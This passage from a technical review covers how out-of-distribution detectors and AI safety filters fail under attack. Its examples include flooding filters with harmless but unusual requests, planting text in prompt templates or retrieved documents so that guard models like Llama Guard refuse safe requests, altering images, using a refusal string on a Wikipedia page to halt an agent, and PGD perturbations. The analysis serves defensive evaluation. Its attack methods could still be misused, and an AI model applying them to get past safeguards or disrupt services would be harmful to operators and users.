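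Class-wise thresholds also don't protect against an attacker who picks unusual examples within a class. As with a single threshold, such an attacker could double the overall false alarm rate with about 5.3% of the traffic.

### Testing an input against every class

A different rule gives a guarantee for true classes. In *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems*, Guan and Tibshirani (2019) use a score s(x, j) that measures how unusual an input x would be as a member of class j. They set each threshold τⱼ using calibration inputs that truly belong to class j, and flag x only if s(x, j) > τⱼ for every known class j.

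Suppose a new input belongs to class y. Under label shift, its score s(x, y) is exchangeable with the calibration scores of class y, however common that class has become, so the chance that it exceeds τ_y is at most α. The detector flags an input only if its score for every class exceeds that class's threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is also at most α. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) shows that a guarantee of this kind holds for every mix of classes without an estimate of the new mix. Averaged over possible calibration sets, no change in class shares can push the false alarm rate above α, although an attacker may still be able to lower it.

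The drawback is that an OOD input needs to resemble only one class to pass. In a simulation by Guan and Tibshirani with two known classes, a method that modelled the density of each class separately caught 46% of the outliers, while their own method, BCOPS, caught 84%. Both accepted 96% or 97% of the inputs from each known class as members of that class, so methods with similar false alarm guarantees can have very different detection rates. BCOPS does better because it learns to separate each class from a batch of unlabelled incoming data, but it therefore has to keep learning from inputs an attacker may control.

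Guan and Tibshirani also tested BCOPS on network intrusion data, with normal traffic and two kinds of attack as known classes. The outliers were other intrusions, which made up about 3.5% of the test data. BCOPS could catch an estimated 95% of these with α set to only 0.05%. The training set had around 180,000 examples for three known classes, far more per class than most image classifiers have. Podkopaev and Ramdas warn that splitting the calibration data among many classes can make the method much less efficient. Each class also needs at least 19 calibration examples for a 5% target.

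### Reweighting the calibration set

An operator can also keep a single threshold and move it when the class mix changes. If class j made up a share pⱼ of the calibration set and now makes up qⱼ of the ID traffic, each of its calibration examples gets the weight wⱼ = qⱼ/pⱼ. The new threshold is the score below which 95% of the total weight lies. If a class grows from 1% to 10% of the traffic, each of its examples counts ten times, so a few scores can move the threshold a lot.

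Podkopaev and Ramdas tested this kind of correction on prediction sets for wine quality, changing the shares of three classes from 10%, 40% and 50% to 40%, 50% and 10%. With the true weights, the sets contained the correct label about as often as intended. Estimated weights did slightly worse, but still much better than no correction. Their guarantee for estimated weights holds only as the amount of data grows without limit. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) gives a guarantee for finite samples by allowing for a range of plausible weights. *Split Conformal Prediction with Label-Shift-Adjusted Bayesian Scores* (2026), which studies regression rather than classification, found that coverage became somewhat less accurate for every method it tested as the shift grew.

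OOD inputs can distort the estimated class mix. For example, two equally common classes might have false alarm rates of 2% and 8% under the original threshold. If 30% of the traffic is OOD and the classifier assigns all of it to the second class, the apparent mix is 35% and 65%. The expected false alarm rate then seems to be 5.9%, so the operator raises the threshold to bring it back to 5%. But the ID mix hasn't changed, so the true rate falls to roughly 4.2% and OOD inputs pass more easily.

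*Open Set Label Shift with Test Time Out-of-Distribution Reference* (Ye, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2025) uses a classifier and an OOD detector to estimate the class mix and the share of OOD inputs together. The correction therefore depends on the detector that the operator is trying to correct. Guan and Tibshirani instead estimate the mix from regions where a known class is common and where they assume outliers never occur. An attacker who can place OOD inputs in those regions would break that assumption.

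### Counting alarms class by class

Operators can also leave the thresholds unchanged and compare the number of alarms in each predicted class with its usual level. Suppose a class receives 1,000 of the day's 100,000 inputs and normally produces 50 alarms. If 500 OOD inputs arrive, the classifier assigns them all to that class and the detector flags half of them, the class's alarm count rises from 50 to 300. The overall share of flagged inputs rises only from 5.0% to 5.2%.

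Small classes are hard to monitor this way. A class with 100 inputs a day produces about 5 alarms, with a standard deviation of about 2, so even a day with twice as many alarms could be due to chance. With 1,000 classes, a warning level of three standard deviations would produce at least one unnecessary warning on a typical day.

An attacker can avoid these checks by spreading inputs over many classes. If 1,000 extra alarms are divided evenly among 1,000 classes, each class gets only one more, which nobody would notice in the class counts. The daily total, however, would rise from 5,000 to 6,000.

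## Legitimate requests that trip language model and web filters

Many websites and language models use filters that score each request and, if the score exceeds a fixed threshold, block it or pass it on for closer inspection. Harmless requests are the ID inputs, and attacks are the inputs the filter should catch. Even without an attacker, the false alarm rate can be several times its target because real users write differently from the people who wrote the calibration examples. An attacker can raise the rate by sending harmless requests that look unusual, or by inserting text into other people's requests.

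### What the filters measure

Some of these filters work like OOD detectors and measure how far a request differs from normal ones. Others are trained on labelled attacks or compare each request with known unsafe examples.

| Filter | What it screens | What a high score means | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | Prompts | The prompt leaves an unusual trace in the model's layers | Departure from normal |
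| Windowed perplexity | Prompts | A stretch of the text is improbable | Departure from normal |
| Anomaly baseline | Web requests | A value has an unusual length or mix of characters | Departure from normal |
| GradSafe | Prompts | The model's gradients resemble those for unsafe prompts | Comparison with examples |
| HiddenDetect | Prompts | The model's internal state resembles a refusal | Comparison with refusals |
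| Linear probe | Prompts | The model's internal state looks malicious | Trained classifier |
| ModernBERT, n-gram model | Web requests | The text resembles known attacks | Trained classifier |
| Jev, Clef | Web requests | The model answers that the request is probably an attack | General-purpose decision model |
| Llama Guard | Prompts and replies | No score: the model writes "safe" or "unsafe" | Trained classifier |

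In the experiments below, every filter except Llama Guard uses a threshold set at a percentile of the scores of harmless requests. Llama Guard, a family of guard models from Meta, has a built-in decision rule.

Detectors that measure departure from normal flag harmless requests because they are unusual, while trained classifiers often flag them because they share surface features with attacks. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces needless refusals by language models to harmless cues that the models learned during safety training to associate with refusing. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), which introduced MTK, reports that safety-related keywords can trigger such refusals. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, written for an older model, told customers that the company's classifiers sometimes flag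 legitimate requests and are sensitive to patterns that resemble obfuscation or jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model produce something it would otherwise refuse.

### Curated prompts and real users

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (*Beyond AUROC*, 2026) measured how well thresholds carry over from curated prompts to real ones. They tested five jailbreak detectors on four open language models: Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna. For each pairing of detector and model, they set a threshold that gave a 5% false alarm rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then applied it to 500 harmless prompts from each of two collections of real chatbot conversations, ToxicChat and WildChat.

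The main case was MTK, which compares each prompt with 800 harmless and 800 malicious reference prompts. At each layer of the language model, it orders the references by their distance from the prompt and computes the average position of the k nearest harmless ones. This average is (k + 1)/2 if the k nearest references are all harmless, and higher otherwise. An isolation forest, a standard anomaly detection method, then scores how unusual the sequence of averages across layers is. So although MTK uses malicious examples, it flags prompts that depart from the normal pattern.

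On Llama 2, the threshold kept MTK's false alarm rate close to 5% on Dolly prompts that Tehabsim and colleagues had held back. On ToxicChat, the rate was 11.6% for Llama 3, 23.6% for Llama 2, 25.2% for Vicuna and 27.2% for Mistral. The table shows the ranges for all five detectors and the average share of attacks they caught on Llama 2 across twelve jailbreak families.

| Detector | False alarm rate on ToxicChat, across four models | Attacks caught with the Dolly threshold | Attacks caught with a ToxicChat threshold |
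|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 11.6% to 27.2% | 96.5% | 57.0% |
| Linear probe | 12.4% to 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% to 30.4% | 77.5% | 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect | 2.6% to 9.8% | 62.0% | 48.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 12.2% to 17.4% | 34.3% | 25.2% |

Chance explains little of this. With only 200 calibration prompts, it could plausibly produce a measured false alarm rate of up to about 9%, but 16 of the 20 combinations exceeded that on ToxicChat. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 exceeded 5%.

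The size of the calibration set isn't the main cause either. When Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat, the false alarm rate was lower than with Dolly. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak also made little difference. For MTK and the linear probe, part of the cause is that Dolly supplied 300 of their 800 harmless reference prompts. The calibration prompts were different prompts from Dolly, so these detectors gave them especially low anomaly scores, which made the threshold too low for prompts from other sources.

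An engineer can lower the false alarm rate by setting the threshold on real users' prompts. When MTK's threshold was set on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts, its false alarm rate on other ToxicChat prompts was between 3.2% and 5.4%. But with that threshold, the detector caught only 55% to 74% of attacks on average, depending on the language model. Its earlier 96.5% detection rate on Llama 2 depended on a threshold that flagged nearly a quarter of real users' harmless prompts.

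For some attacks, a small change in the threshold greatly changes the share caught. On Llama 2, MTK caught 11.4% of the SAA family of jailbreaks at a false alarm rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. This sensitivity isn't visible in the AUROC for the family, which was 94.2%. An operator who raises the threshold slightly to reduce false alarms could therefore miss most of a family of attacks. At a stricter false alarm target of 1%, none of the detectors that use the language model's internals caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average.

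The exact figures may not apply to current systems, since the four language models date from 2023 and 2024 and WildChat's harmless labels were assigned automatically. But *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found a similar problem in a classifier trained to detect prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a language model reads). Harmless documents of the kind that can carry such instructions scored so high that a 1% false alarm rate required the maximum threshold of 1.0. At that threshold, the classifier missed 98.3% and 99.3% of the attacks in two test collections.

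An attacker could exploit the gap between curated and real prompts by sending ordinary chat messages. If a service's usual traffic resembled Dolly, the weighted average implies that MTK's false alarm rate on Mistral would double from 5% to 10% once messages like those in ToxicChat made up about 23% of the traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues did not test this, but they found that replacing some of MTK's reference prompts changed which attacks it caught.

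### Flooding a web filter with harmless requests

Someone who wants more false alarms can look for harmless requests that resemble attacks. *Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, 2026) measured how well this would work against a two-tier web filter. A fast model scores every request, lets most through and escalates the rest to a slow tier, which may be a person or a large language model. The threshold escalates about 5% of ordinary requests.

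The fast models included Jev and Clef, two decision models released in autumn 2026 by TypeSafe and Cloudflare. They take a request and a question, such as whether the request is an attack, and return a probability. They need no training on the website's own traffic. Kisielewicz and colleagues also trained two models on labelled attacks: ModernBERT, a small language model, and an n-gram model, which looks at short strings of characters.

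The harmless requests came from a recording of people using 692 real websites. Before running any model, the researchers chose ten patterns that often set off hand-written security rules, such as quotation marks next to database commands. They found 503 matches among 64,068 harmless requests, or about 0.8%. Most of the matches came from ordinary page behaviour, such as advertising code that a page had failed to fill in.

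Clef escalated 8.2% of these attack-like requests and the n-gram model 33.5%. A slow tier that can examine ten requests per second would reach capacity at about 200 ordinary requests per second, but at far fewer attack-like ones. The table also shows results for a sample of 300 harmless requests padded with about 3,000 characters of meaningless parameters.

| Fast tier | Attack-like requests escalated | Requests per second to fill the slow tier | Padded requests escalated | Padded requests per second to fill it |
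|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clef | 8.2% | 122 | 97% | 10 |
| Jev | 10.1% | 99 | 43% | 23 |
| ModernBERT | 15% to 23% | 43 to 67 | 50% | 20 |
| N-gram model | 33.5% | 30 | 0% | Padding does not help |

These speeds assume that the slow tier handles no other requests. A website with ten million requests a day receives about 116 per second, and at a 5% escalation rate, normal traffic already uses 5.8 of the ten places available each second. An attacker would then need only about 51 attack-like requests per second against Clef, or four to five padded ones. All of these speeds are calculated from escalation rates that the researchers measured on recorded requests, without flooding a working service.

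An attacker who can query a model can also test requests in advance and keep only those it escalates. Clef escalated 49% of the 51 attack-like requests that Jev escalated, compared with 8.2% of the full set. About 20 of these selected requests per second would fill the slow tier behind Clef, even though the attacker had tested them only on Jev. The selection helped much less against ModernBERT, which escalated 14% to 33% of the 51 requests, depending on which attacks it had trained on, compared with 15% to 23% of all the attack-like requests. An operator who trains a private model therefore has some protection against this selection, but not against padding.

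Padding is hard to block because some real requests are just as long. The shortest padded request had 3,281 characters, and a rule that refused anything that long would also refuse 7.0% of the distinct requests in the original recording. That is more than the 5% of ordinary requests that the filter was supposed to escalate, and the rule would turn these customers away without any review.

The calibration data may partly explain the effect of padding. Kisielewicz and colleagues set their thresholds on harmless requests of at most 1,000 characters, so the padded requests were longer than any used for calibration. Including long requests in the calibration set would probably raise the thresholds and reduce false alarms, but it might also let more attacks through. The researchers did not test this.

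The anomaly baseline, which measures only how far a request is from normal, was the most vulnerable to padding. It escalated 3% of the sample before padding and 100% afterwards. The n-gram model escalated none of the padded harmless requests, but padding reduced the share of attacks it escalated from 58% to 15%. The OWASP Core Rule Set, a widely used collection of hand-written rules, performed best. Two versions escalated 3% and 5% of the padded harmless requests and still escalated 95% of the padded attacks.

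Putting those rules in front of Jev might therefore limit a padded flood, because Jev would see only the requests the rules ranked most suspicious. Kisielewicz and colleagues tested this arrangement for cost and detection, but not against flooding. When the rules passed on the top 20% of traffic, the combination escalated 73% of recent exploits, compared with 98% for Jev alone.

Training a classifier on more attacks can create new false alarms. In one test, the malicious value in each of 62 exploit requests was replaced with a legitimate one. Jev escalated 37% of these harmless copies and Clef 27%. Training on older exploits raised the share escalated from 2% to 89% for ModernBERT and from 0% to 52% for the n-gram model. These two models had learned to recognise the general form of vulnerability scanners' requests, so an attacker could send harmless requests in that form to trigger false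 alarms.

The false alarm rate also varies between websites, much as it does between image classes. Among 21 websites with at least 50 harmless test requests each, Jev escalated no requests from 11 websites and 88% of the requests from one, whose software kept sending a stray pair of curly brackets. If that website made up 6% of the traffic through a shared filter, and the rate for the other traffic was 5%, the overall rate would double to about 10%.

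### Inserting text into other people's requests

An attacker who can add text to other users' requests can get the filter to reject them, whereas flooding does not change the filter's decisions on those requests. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025) tested this on language model filters in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, first released in 2024. In their main scenario, the attacker alters the template that a user's software adds to every prompt, perhaps by exploiting a security flaw. The user types a harmless question, and the filter receives it along with a short piece of text planted by the attacker.

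The table shows the share of safe requests that each model rejected. The attacker either knew the model's internal parameters or could only send it queries and read the replies.

| Model | Attacker's access | Rejected, text at the end | Rejected, text at a random position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Parameters | 96.3% | 53.5% |
| Llama Guard 2 | Parameters | 97.2% | 79.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Parameters | 98.8% | 83.5% |
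| Llama Guard 3 | Queries only | 85.1% | 51.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | Queries only | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o | Queries only | 15.5% | 12.0% |

Llama Guard 3 still rejected over 97% of safe requests when the planted text was limited to ordinary English words. The newer versions of Llama Guard were more vulnerable than the first, most clearly when the text appeared at a random position. The planted text got short user prompts rejected more easily than long ones.

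GPT-4o was much more resistant. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models which reason before answering are less affected by meaningless text, but OpenAI did not design GPT-4o as a reasoning model, so this explanation is doubtful. Limited access doesn't fully explain the result either, because an attacker with the same limited access got Llama Guard 3 to reject 85.1% of requests. When requests contained text that worked on Llama Guard 3, GPT-4o rejected only 0.7% of them, while Llama Guard 2, a more closely related model, rejected 65.8%.

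The researchers tried two existing defences against jailbreaks on the open models. One makes random changes to the prompt before the filter reads it, and the other adds protective text found by optimisation. These lowered the attack's success rate to around 40% at best. But with these defences, the filter caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and wrongly rejected more than 10% of safe ones, even when there was no attack.

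A simpler remedy is to delete the planted text. It sits in a template or configuration file on the user's side, where someone who notices repeated refusals can find it. Zhang and colleagues recommend checking the whole path of a request when many requests fail. The attack affects only people whose software the attacker has altered, so an operator who watches the overall false alarm rate may not notice it.

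### Planted documents and altered images

Attackers may not need access to the user's software if the language model reads material from elsewhere. Many systems search a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question, then give the model both the question and the passages. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) showed that one planted document could make such a system refuse a particular question, although the documents produced by the paper's main new method were easy to detect.

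Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Hoist with His Own Petard*, used planted text to trigger the language model's safety training. They tested eight models on three collections of questions, excluding questions that the system could not answer even without the planted text. With one planted text per question, GPT-4 failed to answer 79.3% of the questions in one collection and about 25% in each of the other two. The other models failed on 26% to 97%. These figures include replies such as "I don't know", so some of the failures may not have been safety refusals. The planted texts made up at most about 0.1% of the documents, so checking a random sample of the documents would probably miss them.

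*Refusing Safe Prompts for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2024) introduced a method that slightly changes a harmless picture so that a model refuses safe questions about it. The three defences tested in the paper reduced these refusals but made the model less accurate, less efficient or both.

Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, developed a stronger attack and tested it on four guard models that check images and text together, including Llama Guard 3 Vision. In their scenario, an attacker posts altered pictures online, and the guard rejects ordinary requests from people who download and use them. The attacker knows the guard's parameters but not what the user will ask. In one set of tests, the four guards rejected 75.6% to 85.9% of requests with altered pictures, compared with 62% to 69% for the 2024 method. The guards rejected almost none of the requests with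 the original pictures, but Shi and colleagues had already removed pictures and questions that caused false alarms.

Pictures made for one guard caused another to reject at most 3.7% of requests, probably because the guards process images differently. An operator who keeps the guard's parameters secret is therefore much safer from this attack. Simple image processing helps less. When the pictures were altered less, Llama Guard 3 Vision rejected 78.4% of requests. Compressing them as JPEG files reduced this to 71.2%, blurring to 67.0% and averaging neighbouring pixels to 61.4%. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often people would pick up such pictures, and that frequency limits how far the attack could raise a service's overall false alarm rate.

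Attackers can also target a guardrail's response time. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a guardrail set to block any action it could not judge within 30 seconds. After they hid text on the pages a web-browsing agent visited, the guardrail blocked 34 of 55 legitimate actions by the agent.

At least one method of causing refusals has been used outside the laboratory. Anthropic published a test string that made its Claude models stop with a refusal, so that developers could check how their software would respond. *The Refusal String Attack* (2026) describes how someone put the string on a Wikipedia talk page that an automated agent read regularly, which ended the agent's session each time. This required only the ability to edit the page. A better threshold would not have helped, because the filter was working as Anthropic intended. According to Frichette, in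 *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, Anthropic had changed this behaviour by May 2026, and the string no longer works.

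## Perturbing individual inputs, and defences that harden the score

Inserted text can push a request over a language model filter's threshold, and small pixel changes can push an image over an image detector's threshold. An attacker can compute pixel changes separately for each image that raise an ordinary image's score until the detector flags it, or lower an OOD image's score until it passes. These attacks don't change the threshold or the mix of classes.

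### The two attacks

Let S be the OOD score, τ the fixed threshold and ε the largest change allowed to any pixel value. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ within that limit.

- To cause a false alarm, the attacker takes an ID input x and makes S(x + δ) as high as possible. The attack succeeds if S(x + δ) > τ.
- To cause a missed detection, the attacker takes an OOD input x and makes S(x + δ) as low as possible. The attack succeeds if S(x + δ) ≤ τ.

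Colour values in a digital image usually run from 0 to 255. A limit of 1/255 lets the attacker change each value by one step, and 8/255 allows eight steps, or about 3% of the range. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) studied both attacks in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* and wrote that they knew of no earlier work on attacking ID inputs. In their example, a detector rejects a slightly altered stop sign, so the system doesn't act on it. They argue that the altered image still shows a stop sign and is therefore still an ID input, so the alarm is false.

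The usual way to find a perturbation is projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Start from a random change within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the score, which gives, for every pixel value, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the score.
3. Move every value one small step in the direction that helps the attack.
4. Pull back any value that has moved further than ε from the original or left the valid range.
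5. Repeat, typically 10 to 100 times.

The attacker needs the classifier's internal parameters and the score's formula to compute the gradient. PGD may miss the most damaging perturbation, so a measured success rate is a lower bound on what a better attack could achieve.

An attacker can also use PGD to change the classifier's answer, ignoring the detector. *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) calls these label attacks, as opposed to uncertainty attacks, which change how certain the model appears to be. A label attack also changes the OOD score as a side effect, but does not always raise it.

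### False alarm rates at a fixed threshold

The clearest measurements of the false alarm rate at a fixed threshold come from label attacks on ID images. Chen and colleagues ran PGD against CIFAR-10 classifiers with a limit of 1/255. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 detectors against four label attacks. These included PGD, with a limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10; the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step; and DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer.

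The table shows the share of perturbed CIFAR-10 images that each detector flagged at a threshold that flagged 5% of unaltered images. The Mahalanobis score measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class average, allowing for how much the features normally vary.

| Score | PGD, 1/255 (Chen) | PGD, 8/255 (Lorenz) | Single step, 8/255 (Lorenz) | DeepFool (Lorenz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
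| Maximum softmax | 10.8% | 0.7% | 32.8% | 60.2% |
| ODIN | 4.0% | 0.3% | 26.4% | 39.8% |
| Energy | not tested | 0.4% | 24.4% | 48.8% |
| Nearest neighbour | not tested | 35.1% | 38.8% | 61.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 7.1% | 52.2% | 35.8% | 46.0% |

The same kind of attack can therefore move the rate in either direction. With a limit of 8/255, PGD probably pushes images far into a wrong class, where the classifier is very confident, so the maximum softmax score falls and alarms almost disappear. DeepFool stops just past the boundary between two classes, where the classifier is unsure, and the detector flags most images. The nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis scores depend on features rather than confidence, which may be why PGD raises their alarm rates.

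Lorenz and colleagues treat the perturbed images as inputs that a detector should catch, so they consider the 0.7% too low. By Chen and colleagues' definition, every alarm on these images is false. An operator may reasonably want an alarm for an image that someone has altered to fool the classifier, but a reviewer has to deal with the alarm whether or not it counts as false.

### What FPR95 measures during an attack

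Attacks aimed at the detector itself are stronger, but researchers usually report their effects as FPR95 or AUROC. Chen and colleagues perturbed both ID and OOD images by up to 1/255, using ten steps. For a CIFAR-10 detector trained with outlier exposure, a method that adds unusual images to the training data, FPR95 rose from 4.47% to 99.99%. FPR95 resets the threshold on the perturbed ID images, so any rise in their scores leads to extra missed detections. An operator with a fixed threshold would therefore not necessarily miss 99.99% of OOD images.

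In the earlier bell-curve example, suppose an attacker raises every ID score by two standard deviations and leaves the OOD inputs alone.

| Situation | False alarm rate | Missed detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 5% | 8.8% |
| After the attack, same threshold | 64% | 8.8% |
| After the attack, threshold reset to compute FPR95 | 5% | 74% |

The operator would face many more false alarms and miss no more OOD inputs than before, while the benchmark would show more missed OOD inputs and no more false alarms. This mismatch does not arise when the attacker perturbs only OOD inputs, because the tester sets the threshold on unaltered ID images. FPR95 is then the missed detection rate that the operator would see.

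AUROC can still give a lower bound on the false alarm rate. Let F be the false alarm rate under attack and M the missed detection rate for unaltered OOD inputs, both at the fixed threshold. Whenever an OOD input lies above the threshold and a perturbed ID input lies at or below it, the two are in the right order. The AUROC with only ID inputs perturbed is therefore at least (1 − M)(1 − F), and so

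F ≥ 1 − AUROC / (1 − M)

If a paper doesn't report M, its AUROC without an attack (clean AUROC) gives an upper bound. At a 5% false alarm rate, M is at most (1 − clean AUROC) / 0.05, because the detector ranks every pair of a flagged ID input and a missed OOD input in the wrong order.

Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) published the figures needed for this calculation in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*. They attacked the detectors with PGD, using a limit of 8/255, and perturbed ID images, OOD images or both. For a vision transformer, a large image classifier, with the Mahalanobis score, AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 99.5% without an attack and 13.6% with the ID images perturbed. M was therefore at most 10%, so the false alarm rate under attack must have been at least 85%. At that rate, perturbed images would double the overall false alarm rate if they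 made up about 6% of the traffic.

For most of the other detectors tested, the clean AUROC is too low for the bound to be useful. Whether perturbing ID or OOD images lowers the AUROC more also varies. Perturbing the OOD images instead lowered the same transformer's AUROC only to 49.5%. *Perturb-and-Compare Approach for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples in Constrained Access Environments* (2024) found the opposite for a score based on entropy, which is high when a classifier spreads its probability over many classes. Perturbing the ID images lowered its AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 89.9% to 47.4%, and perturbing the OOD images lowered it to 13.8%.

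### Getting OOD images past the detector

Song, Sehwag and colleagues (2020) measured missed detections more directly in *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning*. They set the thresholds of six detectors so that 95% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images passed, then perturbed OOD images by up to 8/255. Their attack had to fool the detector and make the classifier give a label the attacker chose. On three collections of photographs, between 82.5% and 100% of the perturbed images passed, and almost all of those received the chosen label. ODIN missed 30.3% of one collection before the attack and all of it afterwards. Images of random noise were harder to disguise, and two of the six detectors still caught all of them.

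Larger models trained on more data did not solve the problem. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, attacked the scores of a large vision transformer that was among the best detectors of its time. The ID images came from CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, and the OOD inputs were 128 CIFAR-10 images. Fort reports measured results only for perturbing the OOD images. For the other direction, making an ID image look OOD, Fort gives one example, a picture of a crab whose score rose from about 1,000, typical of ID images, to about 2,800, typical of OOD ones.

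Perturbations limited to 1/255 cut the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score from 97.98% to 41.33%, and that of maximum softmax from 94.28% to 27.48%. The AUROC of a detector built on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, fell from 94.68% to below 10%. The relative Mahalanobis score, which subtracts the input's distance from the training data as a whole, did better, at 71.84%. Averaging the scores of two models also helped. In a separate test at a lower image resolution, the AUROC of the two-model average of the relative score fell from 97.69% to 78.64%.

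An attacker who can upload only small images is much weaker than Fort's headline results suggest. The transformer enlarges 32 × 32 images to 384 × 384 before scoring them, and Fort's main attack changed the enlarged version, which has 144 times as many pixels. When the attack changed only the small original, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score stayed at 93.11%.

### Training on perturbed images

Adversarial training adds perturbed examples to a classifier's training data so that the classifier learns to give the right output for them. Detectors trained this way resist different attacks, depending on which inputs were perturbed during training.

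*ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) trains on outliers, which are images from outside the known classes, and perturbs only those. Its classifier has an extra output for "none of the known classes", which serves as the OOD score. Before each round of training, the method scores 400,000 candidate outliers and keeps 100,000 that the current model separates poorly from ID images. PGD then perturbs half of each batch of these outliers. On CIFAR-10, ATOM's miss rate rose from 1.69% on unaltered OOD images to 20.55% on perturbed ones, while that of ordinary outlier exposure rose from 3.66% to 99.94%. These tests left the ID images clean, so the figures hold for a fixed threshold.

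ATOM is not trained to resist attacks that cause false alarms. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues perturbed ID images by up to 8/255, its AUROC fell from 98.3% to 15.6%. By the same calculation as before, its false alarm rate must have been at least 76%. An operator who chose ATOM for its low missed detection rate could be very vulnerable to an attacker trying to cause false alarms.

ALOE, the defence in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, trains the classifier on perturbed ID images and perturbed outliers. The classifier learns to label the ID images correctly and to spread its probability evenly over all classes for the outliers. When ID and OOD test images were both perturbed by up to 1/255, ALOE's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 91.26%, compared with 25.13% for outlier exposure. With perturbations of up to 4/255, ALOE's AUROC was 75.52%. The classifier's accuracy on unaltered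 images barely changed on CIFAR-10, but fell from 75.26% to 71.62% on CIFAR-100.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues retrained ALOE with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and attacked it at the same strength. With the maximum softmax score, its AUROC was 84.3% without an attack, 66.4% with ID images perturbed, 53.8% with OOD images perturbed and 28.7% with both. They found that some earlier defences had looked strong because their developers had tested them with label attacks. OSAD, for example, had an AUROC of 81.3% under a label attack on ID images but 54.4% when the attack targeted the detector.

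Their own defence, ATD, trains a separate network to tell the features of ID images from those of real and artificial outliers. The features come from a classifier that has already been adversarially trained. ATD's AUROC was 83.7% with ID images perturbed, 86.2% with OOD images perturbed, and 69.3% with both perturbed. These results were far better than those of anything else they tested, but they did not report a false alarm rate at a fixed threshold, and ATD's clean AUROC of 94.3% is too low for the bound to give one.

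Adversarial training can also make a detector worse at catching unaltered inputs. In tests by Song and colleagues, it raised the share of unaltered photographs that ODIN missed from 17.8% to 65.3% in one collection and from 24.7% to 72.8% in another. ODIN then missed only 46.8% of the perturbed photographs in the first collection, so an attacker who only wanted to evade detection would have done better to send them unaltered. The attack was also designed to force a chosen label, which made it a poor test of detection alone.

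### Smoothing the score with random noise

Smoothing works with a classifier that someone has already trained. The detector adds random noise to several copies of the input, scores each copy and takes the median, so a perturbation has to move the scores of most noisy copies rather than just one. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, add a measure of how much the scores vary. Their method, ROSS, works as follows, with higher scores meaning more unusual inputs:

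1. Make 25 copies of the input and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.1 to each, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.
2. Score every copy with an existing method, such as maximum softmax or energy.
3. Compute the median score m, and the median distance d of the 25 scores from m. A large d means that the score is unstable.
4. Compare m with a constant c, the 95th percentile of m over a held-out set of ID images.
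5. If m is at least c, the final score is m. If m is below c, the final score is c − (c − m)(1 + λ/d), where λ = 0.05.

The last step further lowers the scores of inputs that already look ordinary, and lowers them most when those scores are stable. It is based on the observation that noise tends to change the scores of OOD images more than those of ID images.

However, the last step never moves an input across c, so an operator who uses c as the fixed threshold gets the same alarms from ROSS as from the median alone. Stoica and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10, with the entropy-based score GEN, ROSS missed 45.77% of unaltered OOD images and the median alone missed 53.79%. An improvement that large implies that the threshold computed on the test images was below c. On CIFAR-100, ROSS missed 69.48% and the median alone missed 69.45%.

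#### Results in both directions

Stoica and colleagues attacked ID and OOD images separately. The table shows the missed detection rate for perturbed OOD images and AUROC for perturbed ID images, where FPR95 would be misleading. Results are for CIFAR-10, averaged over six collections of OOD images. The fDBD score estimates how close an input lies to the boundaries between classes. PRO, an earlier method, scores each input after perturbing it to lower the classifier's confidence.

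| Detector | AUROC, ID perturbed, 2/255 | Missed, OOD perturbed, 2/255 | AUROC, ID perturbed, 8/255 | Missed, OOD perturbed, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEN | 72.0% | 93.1% | 26.0% | 99.99% |
| GEN with ROSS | 78.8% | 58.8% | 56.9% | 88.1% |
| fDBD | 76.2% | 79.0% | 35.5% | 99.6% |
| fDBD with PRO | 82.7% | 61.8% | 54.1% | 99.5% |
| fDBD with ROSS | 81.0% | 51.1% | 59.1% | 82.0% |

ROSS improves on the plain scores in both directions, but at 8/255 it still misses more than four in five perturbed OOD images. The published figures are not enough to determine its false alarm rate under attack, F, but F can be at most (1 − AUROC)/M, where M is the missed detection rate for unaltered OOD inputs. For GEN with ROSS, the upper limit is about 46% at 2/255 and 94% at 8/255, though the true rates could be far lower.

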